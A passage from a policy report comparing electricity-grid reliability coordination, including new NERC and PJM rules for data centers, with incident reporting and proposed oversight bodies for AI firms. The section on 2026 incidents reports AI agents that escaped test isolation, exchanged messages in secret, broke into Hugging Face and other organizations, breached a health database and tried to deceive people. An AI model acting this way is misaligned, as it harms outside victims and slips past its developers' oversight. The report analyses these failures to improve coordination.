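Each utility needs only one coordinator, but more coordinators mean more borders to manage. Two coordinators form one pair that must exchange data and agree on procedures, while five form up to ten. In 2003 MISO and PJM each had information about Ohio that the other needed, and neither could direct a remedy on both sides of their border. Several western coordinators could each have a wide view if they received data from the whole interconnection and kept their models up to date. They would still have to agree on what to do, and NERC's rule that they follow the plan of whichever coordinator identifies the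 emergency settles only some disagreements.

The West had no blackout like that of 2011 in the first five years after the switch. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since such blackouts were rare before the switch too. Competition may have made coordination cheaper, but it could also make a coordinator reluctant to give unpopular orders or spend money on training if utilities can respond by hiring another.

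The dispute over western electricity markets is mainly about who controls them. California's governor appoints the five members of its grid operator's board, so utilities elsewhere have been unwilling to let that board set the rules for a market they depend on. A 2025 California law allows the state's operator and utilities to take part, from 2028 at the earliest, in a market governed instead by an independent body, the new Regional Organization for Western Energy. The California operator would keep running the market's software and its own grid.

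Utilities that join would keep their own control rooms, and the new body would not replace the reliability coordinators. Some large western utilities have chosen a competing market run by the Southwest Power Pool. So even if the West solves its governance problem, borders between markets could still cut across the flow of power.

### Britain takes the operator out of the wires company

Until 2024, a subsidiary of National Grid ran the high-voltage system throughout Great Britain. National Grid also owns the transmission lines in England and Wales, and its financial interest in new lines became a more serious conflict as the subsidiary took on more planning work.

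On October 1, 2024, the British government bought the subsidiary for about £630 million and renamed it the National Energy System Operator (NESO). NESO works under a license from the energy regulator, Ofgem, and plans for gas as well as electricity. That wider role might help with fuel problems like those American grid operators face in winter storms, although NESO does not own or run the gas pipelines.

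An early test of the separation came in March 2025, when a fire at a National Grid substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. The government and Ofgem asked NESO to investigate. Its final report in July found that National Grid had detected moisture in part of the transformer in 2018 and had not dealt with it. A year earlier, the investigators would have been criticizing a sister company. An outside agency could have reached the same finding, so the case shows only that the separation removed an obvious conflict of interest.

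NESO has also reordered the queue of projects waiting to connect, which held more than 700 GW, and prioritized under 300 GW of generation and storage. Removing a project from the queue can destroy much of its value, and developers may accept the decision more readily from a body with no wires business. The prioritized projects may still not be built, as has happened with projects in the American queues.

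Public ownership replaces one possible bias with another, because a minister is now NESO's shareholder and NESO advises on the government's energy goals. In November 2024, NESO said that nearly carbon-free electricity by 2030 was achievable but very demanding. Its license is supposed to protect its independence, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an operator without a government owner would have given a more pessimistic answer.

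NESO also has no private shareholders to respond to the kind of rewards and penalties that Pollitt credits with reducing congestion under National Grid, so Ofgem relies more on published assessments of NESO's performance. Britain gave up those incentives to remove a conflict of interest, and two years of operation are too few to tell whether this was worthwhile.

### NERC as a self-regulator

The industry plays a large part in writing NERC's standards. Macey and colleagues argue that three conditions once justified this arrangement: the industry had the right expertise, companies had reasons to police each other, and their interests matched the public's. They think all three have weakened.

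A monopoly utility could recover the cost of precautions, and it wanted its neighbors to be careful too, because their failures could damage its equipment. Competing generators have less reason to pay for precautions, and several companies can blame one another after a failure.

Macey and colleagues acknowledge that expertise is still the strongest argument for self-regulation. But they point out that NERC gets most of its data and modeling from market participants, many of which own traditional power plants. They conclude that NERC has paid too much attention to keeping such plants available and too little to batteries, flexible demand and stronger links between regions. They also say that outdated standards support market rules that favor fossil fuels, and they recommend more direct government oversight.

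Defenders can reply that a government agency would need the same engineers. A rule on how quickly a plant must react to a fault has to match what its equipment can do, and manufacturers and owners know that best. FERC's review also gives the public some protection against rules that suit only the industry. Several proposals for AI safety use NERC as a model partly because it combines industry knowledge with public review.

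The history of cold-weather rules gives some support to each side. After a freeze in the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Macey and colleagues cite reporting that NERC also described in detail how equipment had failed in a cold spell in 2014, and that Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations. Binding national rules took effect only in April 2023, 12 years after the first warning and two years after the disaster in Texas. NERC's engineers had understood the problem long before these rules required plants to address it, and the rules they eventually wrote are among the likely reasons the grid held up in the winters of 2025 and 2026.

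Voting helps explain such delays. Industry segments vote on NERC's draft standards, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, much like a proposal at PJM. A useful rule can stall for years if the companies that would pay for it keep voting no.

NERC's board can intervene when the industry deadlocks over a rule. FERC had ordered rules to keep wind, solar and battery plants connected during brief disturbances on the grid, and the industry voted down the draft. In August 2024 the board used its special authority for the first time, called a technical conference and put a revised draft to a new vote, which passed. NERC's engineers and members still shaped the rule, but they worked under a federal deadline, and the board could have acted without them.

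## Data centers as a new group of firms under grid reliability rules

NERC's standards bind registered companies, which own or run power plants, lines and control rooms. Data centers are customers, and as PJM points out, they do not have to register or follow the standards. In 2024 and 2026, large groups of them disconnected from the grid within seconds of an ordinary line fault. FERC and NERC are now trying to bring their owners under binding rules. The progress so far gives some idea of how fast an established coordinator can extend its rules to firms it has not covered before.

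### Why data centers leave the grid together

When a line short-circuits, the voltage nearby drops until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Servers and their cooling equipment are sensitive even to dips this short, so data centers have uninterruptible power supplies that take over at once. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review from January 2025, explains that the next step depends on the equipment:

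- A battery system usually returns the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
- A rotary system, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, usually keeps supplying them until staff switch back by hand.
- Some sites count the dips. If they detect a certain number within a set time, typically three in one minute, they move to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect them.

Disconnecting from the grid early is a cheap way for a data center's owner to protect expensive equipment. But when data centers disconnect, power plants are still producing electricity for them, so the grid's frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because the lines carry less power. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large plant, but not for the sudden loss of that much demand. Ordinary contingency reserves don't help because they add power when the operator needs to remove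 it. If all the data centers reconnected at the same moment, demand could then exceed supply.

### July 2024 and July 2026

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The breakers isolated the fault in 42 milliseconds, then closed again automatically because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt made the local voltage dip again. NERC counted six dips in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal voltage.

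The customers' own controls took about 1,500 MW of data center demand off the grid. About 1,260 MW of this left at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, when the controls had counted three dips. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer 2025), shows that the loss came from about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, and that no single connection accounted for more than 85 MW. An operator watching only for the failure of its largest single customer would have missed the danger.

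The second event was two and a half times as large. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in the same area, apparently because some bolts had not been tightened properly. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation published with one from the local utility, Dominion, reports that data centers using 2,970 MW left the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two waves. PJM and Dominion both called their findings preliminary. According to Owens, an energy analyst, PJM had at first reported only that the loss was more than 3,000 MW.

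| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand lost** | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| **Highest frequency** | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| **Recovery** | Frequency back to normal in about 4 minutes | Area control error back within its limit in 9 minutes |
| **Return of the data centers** | Most stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

The frequency rose about twice as far above 60 hertz in 2026 as it had in 2024. PJM's exports jumped from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute, so neighboring systems absorbed much of the surplus until PJM could cut the output of its plants. Automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage near the data centers by disconnecting capacitors, which raise it, and generators also helped. No other customers had to lose power.

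In August, PJM said that the grid had not suffered significant reliability impacts. In November, it called such events "serious threats" to the grid. The two statements are consistent, because an event can be dangerous without doing damage, but by November PJM was also asking FERC for new rules.

Dominion's timeline suggests that the two events had much the same cause. In 2024 the line's later reclosing attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first fault, and in 2026 the timing was the same to within about a second. In January 2025 NERC had advised grid companies to consider sensitive customers when setting these intervals. Longer intervals might keep the counters from reaching three in a minute, but they would also keep a line out of service longer after a harmless fault. Dominion may therefore have had good reasons not to change them.

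Either side could have changed its settings, but each had a reasonable basis for its choice. The utility wanted its line back quickly, and the data centers wanted to avoid an unstable supply. The boundary between the utility and its customers has little to do with restructuring. Dominion owns both power plants and lines, but not the equipment inside its customers' buildings.

### What the operators could not predict

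To include such a loss in its contingency analysis, an operator needs to know how each data center will respond to a dip. The response depends on settings that only the owner, or perhaps only the equipment supplier, knows.

On September 9, 2025, NERC sent grid companies a Level 2 alert urging them to improve how they modeled and connected large customers, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). The companies had until January 28, 2026, to report back, according to *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Certrec.

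NERC examined replies covering 33,282 MW of data center demand already in operation and found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, a news report. Many of those sites might stay connected through any ordinary voltage dip. But if a dip affected 4,000 MW of data centers with the same mix, the operator could predict the response of only about 900 MW, and the other 3,100 MW might stay connected or disconnect.

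The uncertainty is worse where data centers are close together, because one voltage dip can reach many of them. The two clusters in northern Virginia can use up to about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, although they may not peak together. The July 2026 loss equaled about 60% of their combined maximum.

### From advice to binding rules

The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC used the replies to argue for a stronger alert, new registration criteria and new standards. NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the third in its history, on May 4, 2026, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

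The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), went to transmission owners, planners, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators. NERC asked them to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its backup power settings, how fast its demand can change and the voltage at which it will reconnect.
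2. Study what would happen if many sites left at once, and find the areas where this could make the grid unstable.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test new sites before they start normal operation, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Correct problems on the grid's side of the connection, and work with customers on keeping their equipment connected through dips.
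6. Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites, and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

The companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer NERC's questions by August 3. As with any NERC alert, they did not have to take the actions in it, and the alert placed no duty on data centers. A utility can require a new customer to provide data before connecting it, but has less leverage over one that has been connected for years.

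In March, NERC told FERC that it would file its first standards for data centers by the end of the year. On July 16, FERC made that plan mandatory in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which directed NERC to file one or more standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC also said it expected the registration rules by December 31. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the schedule was "not optional," according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

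FERC set deadlines but left most of the content to NERC. FERC wanted early measures that would reduce the known risks and could be revised as everyone learned more. The largest disconnection on PJM's system happened six days later.

NERC released its drafts in August. NERC (2026) lists three new standards, and proposed changes to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. The new ones cover:

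- studies and modeling data for connecting computational loads;
- operating data and communications;
- coordination of protective equipment, and monitoring of disturbances.

The draft standards passed their final ballot by October 15 and went to NERC's board, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). NERC had opened them for comment less than two months earlier. By contrast, the industry had voted down a rule requiring wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected during disturbances, and NERC's board had to intervene.

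One reason for the difference may be that the first data center standards put off the hardest issue, which is how well sites must be able to stay connected while voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal. Wharton told PJM's members in August that this phase would not set a minimum for this ability, called "ride-through". NERC expects to add one in 2027. The first phase should therefore show operators more clearly which sites might disconnect, without requiring any of them to stay connected.

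Rather than wait, PJM proposed its own ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 MW or more. On November 16, it asked FERC to approve them, with effect from January 16, 2027 (PJM, 2026). A new site would have to show that it complies before it could connect and operate. An existing site would have a year to comply from that date or from the start of its commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centers had followed them, which is plausible, but PJM is assessing its own proposal.

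NERC also submitted its proposal in November, ahead of FERC's deadline, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. In early December 2026, neither set of rules yet bound any data center:

| Date | Step | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 9, 2025** | NERC's Level 2 alert | Grid companies | Report to NERC by January 28, 2026 |
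| **May 4, 2026** | NERC's Level 3 alert | Grid companies | Acknowledge it by May 11 and report by August 3 |
| **July 16, 2026** | FERC's order | NERC | File standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for more by March 1, 2027 |
| **November 2026** | NERC's filing | Data centers and grid companies | Nothing until FERC approves it |
| **November 16, 2026** | PJM's filing | Data centers of 50 MW or more in PJM | Nothing until FERC approves it |

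### Who will have to register

NERC wants to add two kinds of company to its register, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. In April 2026 it proposed to include sites that use at least 20 MW and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. After receiving comments, it had raised the draft thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts by August.

A higher threshold spares small companies the expense of compliance, but it might leave out demand that affects reliability. In the 2024 event, many losses averaging about 25 MW per connection added up to a large total. That average does not show how many sites would have been exempt from registration, because one site can have several connections and may not have lost all of its demand. NERC will need good data on smaller sites to know whether 50 MW is low enough.

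### The objection to special treatment

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded to the Level 3 alert by asking NERC to recognize how essential data centers are and what their equipment can and cannot do. It also said guidance should "not single out one industry or end-use of electricity for disparate treatment", SAN reports. The coalition argues that data centers can help the grid by encouraging companies to build new power plants.

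Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, replied at its August meeting that the July fault had cleared normally and that data centers were "disconnecting too early". He also recalled that wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of their settings. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. NERC later extended its registration criteria to more of them, and FERC approved the change in June 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025). Data centers are therefore the second group of newcomers to face such rules.

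The coalition's objection to the scope of NERC's new category is still reasonable. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC noted that oil and gas equipment had caused similar incidents elsewhere and presented the same challenges to operators. The Level 2 alert covered large loads in general, including arc furnaces and hydrogen plants, but the new category covers only computing. NERC's reason is that grid companies have long experience with traditional industrial customers and very little with data centers, which are also growing much faster. That justifies starting with data centers, but a rule for any large customer that disconnects too easily would be fairer and would also cover the next new industry.

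The coalition's concern about technical limits also deserves an answer. A data center with a rotary backup system may need new controls or different equipment before it can return to the grid quickly, while another may only have to change a setting. PJM's one-year grace period could be more than enough time to change a setting but barely enough to install new controls or equipment.

### The delay so far

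If FERC accepts PJM's date, new data centers in that region will be required to ride through disturbances starting about 30 months after the July 2024 event. Existing ones will have up to three and a half years from that event to comply, or longer if they have only just opened. The national ride-through standard has no effective date because NERC has not yet filed it.

NERC attributed the Level 3 alert to losses of demand in the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022, according to Utility Dive. The period from the first known incidents to January 2027 is longer, at least four years.

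This is quick for the electricity industry, where binding cold-weather rules for power plants took 12 years after the 2011 freeze. It helped that the same kind of event recurred in the same place, in February 2025 as well as in both Julys, so nobody could dismiss the first as a one-off. FERC also set a deadline. And in 2005 Congress had given NERC authority over everyone who uses the high-voltage grid, so NERC could add data centers by revising its own rules with FERC's approval. If the law had been narrower, NERC might have had to wait for a new one.

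The rulemaking is still slow compared with the industry's growth. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load and forecasts that it could add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. Sites that open before the rules take effect may have to change newly installed equipment.

### Electrical behavior, not computing

These rules concern how a data center uses electricity. FERC's order cites a draft definition of computational load as demand from equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. Under that definition, a site that trains an advanced AI model has the same duties as one that stores photographs if the two are the same size and connect to the grid in the same way.

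In its Level 3 alert, NERC asks grid planners to find out whether a site will train AI models, run finished ones, mine cryptocurrency or provide ordinary storage, because these uses can change the site's demand in different ways. It also wants planners to study a site again if it changes from a cryptocurrency mine to an AI training center. Planners do not ask which model the site is training, what that model can do or whether it is safe.

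The register will list the companies that own or operate the sites. A model developer that only rents servers in someone else's building would probably not have to register. A grid operator may be able to order a site to reduce its demand in an emergency. This could interrupt a training run, but the operator would give the order only because the grid was short of power or unstable.

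## Incident reports on safety coordination among AI firms in 2026

The new grid rules for data centers do not cover the behavior of the AI models running in them. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, often with software tools and internet access. Some disclosures record who noticed the problem, whom they told and who could stop it. Most of the disclosures come from the companies responsible, so they are weaker evidence than an official inquiry into a blackout.

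### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents run by OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI.

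OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26. Together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it gives this sequence:

| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **May 26** | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| **June 27** | OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
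| **July 5** | OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken control of an internal software server | They took the server offline, told the software's maker on July 6 and resumed testing on July 7 |
| **Week of July 13** | Hugging Face detected the break-in but did not know whose agents were responsible | It closed the flaws, replaced credentials, told law enforcement and went public on July 16 |
| **July 17** | OpenAI had learned of the break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
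| **July 19** | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| **July 20** | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that their evidence matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and went public on July 21 |

The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI partly by chance. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and it told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had been in touch three days earlier without realizing that each had evidence the other needed. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the attack began, and nearly eight weeks after one of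 its teams had seen agents reaching the internet.

During the attack, nobody had both the knowledge and the power to end it. Hugging Face could close flaws and revoke credentials, but it could not switch off an unknown company's agents. OpenAI could have switched them off but did not know they were attacking anyone. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

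A shared reporting channel would have done little to limit the damage to Hugging Face. If the company had sent identifying details of the attack to every large developer on July 16, OpenAI might have found the match that day, but the attack was already over. An earlier match could still have helped OpenAI, because agents broke further into its systems on July 19.

A pause after the warnings of June 27 or July 5 would have prevented much more. OpenAI had the authority to order one, but its staff misjudged the danger, as FirstEnergy's did before the 2003 blackout. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize in early July how significant the messages between agents were. An outside coordinator could have stepped in only if OpenAI had reported the warnings and the coordinator had taken them more seriously than OpenAI did.

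OpenAI was much quicker to tell its software supplier, JFrog. Its staff discovered the damage to the internal server on July 5 and reported the software flaw the next day. Companies have well-established ways to report such flaws, because the maker can then fix the product for all its customers. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that this system does not fit an agent that misuses access, because there may be nothing to patch.

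Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI companies. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own servers. Each provider had a sensible reason for its filter, but together the filters obstructed the victim of an attack. Verifying investigators in advance might have avoided this.

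OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping tests and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On June 27, the default was to continue unless staff had a reason to stop. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These changes apply only inside OpenAI, which still decides when to notify anyone else.

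Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of who knew what. They worked at its offices for six days and mostly studied the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13, because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls. Investigators with legal powers would not need an invitation. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

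### Several developers, one contractor

Other incidents happened in tests run by an outside company, Irregular. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from early August, reports that Irregular had mistakenly given Anthropic and OpenAI models access to the internet. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organizations, and an OpenAI model got into a real website. Irregular was also testing the Meta model that attacked another company, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*. Google disclosed an incident too, but The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* mentions it only in passing and does not establish whether Irregular was involved.

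Anthropic made its disclosure on July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its own case involving Irregular the following week. Public announcements may have prompted other developers to check their records, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this, or to determine whether Irregular or one of its clients had already warned the others privately.

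Sharing is especially valuable when several developers depend on one contractor. Suppose three developers each independently have a one in five chance of noticing the contractor's mistake each month. Working alone, each would take five months on average to notice it. If the first to notice told the other two, all three would know after about two months. The contractor could do even better, because once it found the mistake in one client's test, it could check all the others.

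According to Transformer, developers took at least several days to notice these incidents, and weeks or months in some cases. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning 141,000 test transcripts with the help of AI, but the scan missed a fourth, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

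In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access during testing. It announced in August that the models had tried to deceive real people. Because the institute does not sell models, it has less reason to keep such a result quiet than a company that does.

### Website owners and a government

OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on other people's websites. In May they used an old German-language wiki. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this months before it became public in September. According to ITPro, Reuters then reported on ten more sites, drawing on the work of six independent investigators. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the most severe cases first, and that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

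That order of priority is reasonable, since most of this activity resembled spam. But the owner of a small website cannot easily discover that ten others have had the same visitors. AI developers also have no standard like NERC's reporting rules for electricity companies, so each decides what is serious enough to report.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian national healthcare database, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. The case made headlines in September, though the breach may have happened earlier. CNA's brief account does not cover who noticed the breach or how long OpenAI took to tell the Australian government. Australian leaders said they were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses". Those can punish a foreign developer or deter it from repeating the mistake, but they are too slow to stop an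 agent already at work.

### What compute providers did

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alerts and its staff stopped the tests, while Hugging Face credits its own detection system. OpenAI does not credit any cloud provider with detecting the runaway tests or shutting them down, though compute providers, the firms that supply chips and data centers to developers, might seem well placed to do either.

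The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it in the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform had remained secure. OpenAI does not mention any warning or shutdown by Modal. Cloud providers may have helped in ways that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face published, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the providers played no part.

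A provider may also have seen few signs of a problem. It can measure how much computing a customer uses and where the traffic goes, but it often cannot see what a program does inside the customer's software. In the Modal case, the agents stayed within one customer's application and did not break the barriers between customers, which Modal is responsible for. If someone had told a provider which program to stop, it could probably have acted quickly, much as a local utility opens a switch when the system operator orders load shedding. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes making such a request.

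Google designs chips, runs a cloud service and develops models within one company, and it still had an incident, so integration does not rule incidents out. A handful of cases cannot show whether integrated companies have more incidents or fewer. Researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it searched the records to make that comparison. Anthropic's count rose from three to four when its staff looked at more transcripts, and a company that searched less carefully would have reported fewer.

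### Existing channels between developers

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

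- flaws in models and their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking and autonomous action.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways to defeat a model's safeguards), according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum does not publish how many warnings its members sent or how quickly they sent them. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, had said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

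The most specific use of the Forum on record is to detect commercial copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Copying costs all three companies money, so each gains by sharing evidence of it. But a developer that reports a break-in by its own agents gives its rivals and regulators information they could use against it.

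As of September 10, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing on the summer's incidents, though members may have discussed them privately. The agreement could cover an agent that escapes from a test, because its list includes hacking and autonomy. But Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal and Irregular did not belong to the Forum, so a warning shared only among members would not have reached the victim or the contractor. The agreement also gives nobody the power to stop a member's test.

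The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger that duty. NERC separates its information-sharing center from its enforcement staff for much the same reason. The Forum also recommends handling near misses mainly through voluntary channels. OpenAI's warnings of May and June would probably have counted as near misses, so other companies would have heard of them only if OpenAI had recognized their importance and chosen to share them.

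In August an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, led by the chip designer Nvidia, proposed a wider exchange that would also notify affected organizations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance at that point.

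## Proposals for a body to coordinate safety among AI compute and model firms

Some AI developers own the computers they use and others rent them, so the industry is only partly separated. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, placed the most advanced AI research at or with "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers. The main arrangements resemble different kinds of electricity company:

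| Arrangement | Examples | Rough equivalent in electricity |
|---|---|---|
| **Develops models, owns data centers and rents computing to others** | Google, Amazon | An integrated utility that also carries other companies' power |
| **Develops models and owns data centers mainly for its own use** | Meta | A factory with its own power plant |
| **Develops models and rents computing from a partner** | OpenAI from Microsoft, Anthropic from Amazon and Google | An independent generator that depends on a utility's lines |

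The rental examples date from 2024. A developer can add a supplier more easily than a power plant can move to another grid, but it has few suppliers to choose from. According to Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market. Their parent companies also invest in their cloud customers, buy from them and compete with them.

Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have called for structural separation in this market, a rule that bars one company from owning certain adjacent layers of an industry. Ramzanali turned the idea into sample legislation. Under it, a large cloud company could keep its computing hardware and the basic tools for running software on it, but would have to give up AI models, AI applications and other software that depend on that hardware. The separated companies could not share staff or directors.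 Ramzanali also proposes neutrality rules that would require a cloud company to serve similar customers on equal terms, much as Order 888 required of utilities.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the plan does not define "AI company" or explain how the rule would apply to different corporate structures. The plan might apply to Meta, which Ramzanali's rule for cloud companies might not cover.

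Both plans are mainly about competition, but they would also affect safety. A cloud company that can cut off a dangerous customer is more credible if it does not compete with that customer. But Google's managers can now give orders to both its cloud staff and its model staff, whereas two separate companies would need a contract or an outside body to coordinate them. A coordinator can work across integrated companies, as on the American grid, so a breakup does not have to come first.

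Neither plan includes a system operator for AI, which would need live information from many firms and the authority to make any of them stop a computation within minutes. The best-known proposals for an AI regulator, from Christopher Covino, Mark Thomas, Google and Demis Hassabis, would create a rule-maker, closer to NERC than to an operator such as PJM. Heim and colleagues propose something nearer to an operator. Compute providers would check on customers and cut some of them off, but each provider would act only in its own data centers.

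### Rule-makers modeled on NERC and FINRA

Covino, a cybersecurity adviser, proposed a NERC for AI in an article for the think tank CEPA while California was debating its 2024 bill on AI developers. He objected that federal policy put duties on the hospitals and banks that use AI but not on its developers. He thought Congress was more likely to accept an industry body under federal oversight than a new regulator, and he suggested building that body from the Frontier Model Forum. He acknowledged that the grid's self-regulation had taken decades to develop.

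Thomas, then a Harvard law student, chose a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private body writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), published in April, he argued that a developer that spends longer on safety tests loses customers to one that does not. Compulsory membership would hold them all to the same rules. He revised the design in July, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026):

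| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry's seats on the board** | One for each member firm | Elected by the members, and outnumbered by independent directors |
| **Supervising agency** | A new one | A federal AI testing center, enlarged and separated from the standards institute that houses it |
| **Funding** | Fees from AI developers | A levy on compute providers, who would pass it on to their customers |

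Membership would at first cover any developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and, if the industry's answer was inadequate, write its own, a power FERC lacks over NERC. Thomas also proposed that each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee modeled on NERC's technical committee and could take a new risk straight to the board.

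The body would work mostly through examinations, in which its staff would audit how developers train, test and monitor their models. The audits and required safety tests would also cover models used only internally. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. But periodic examinations cannot stop an attack that lasts two days.

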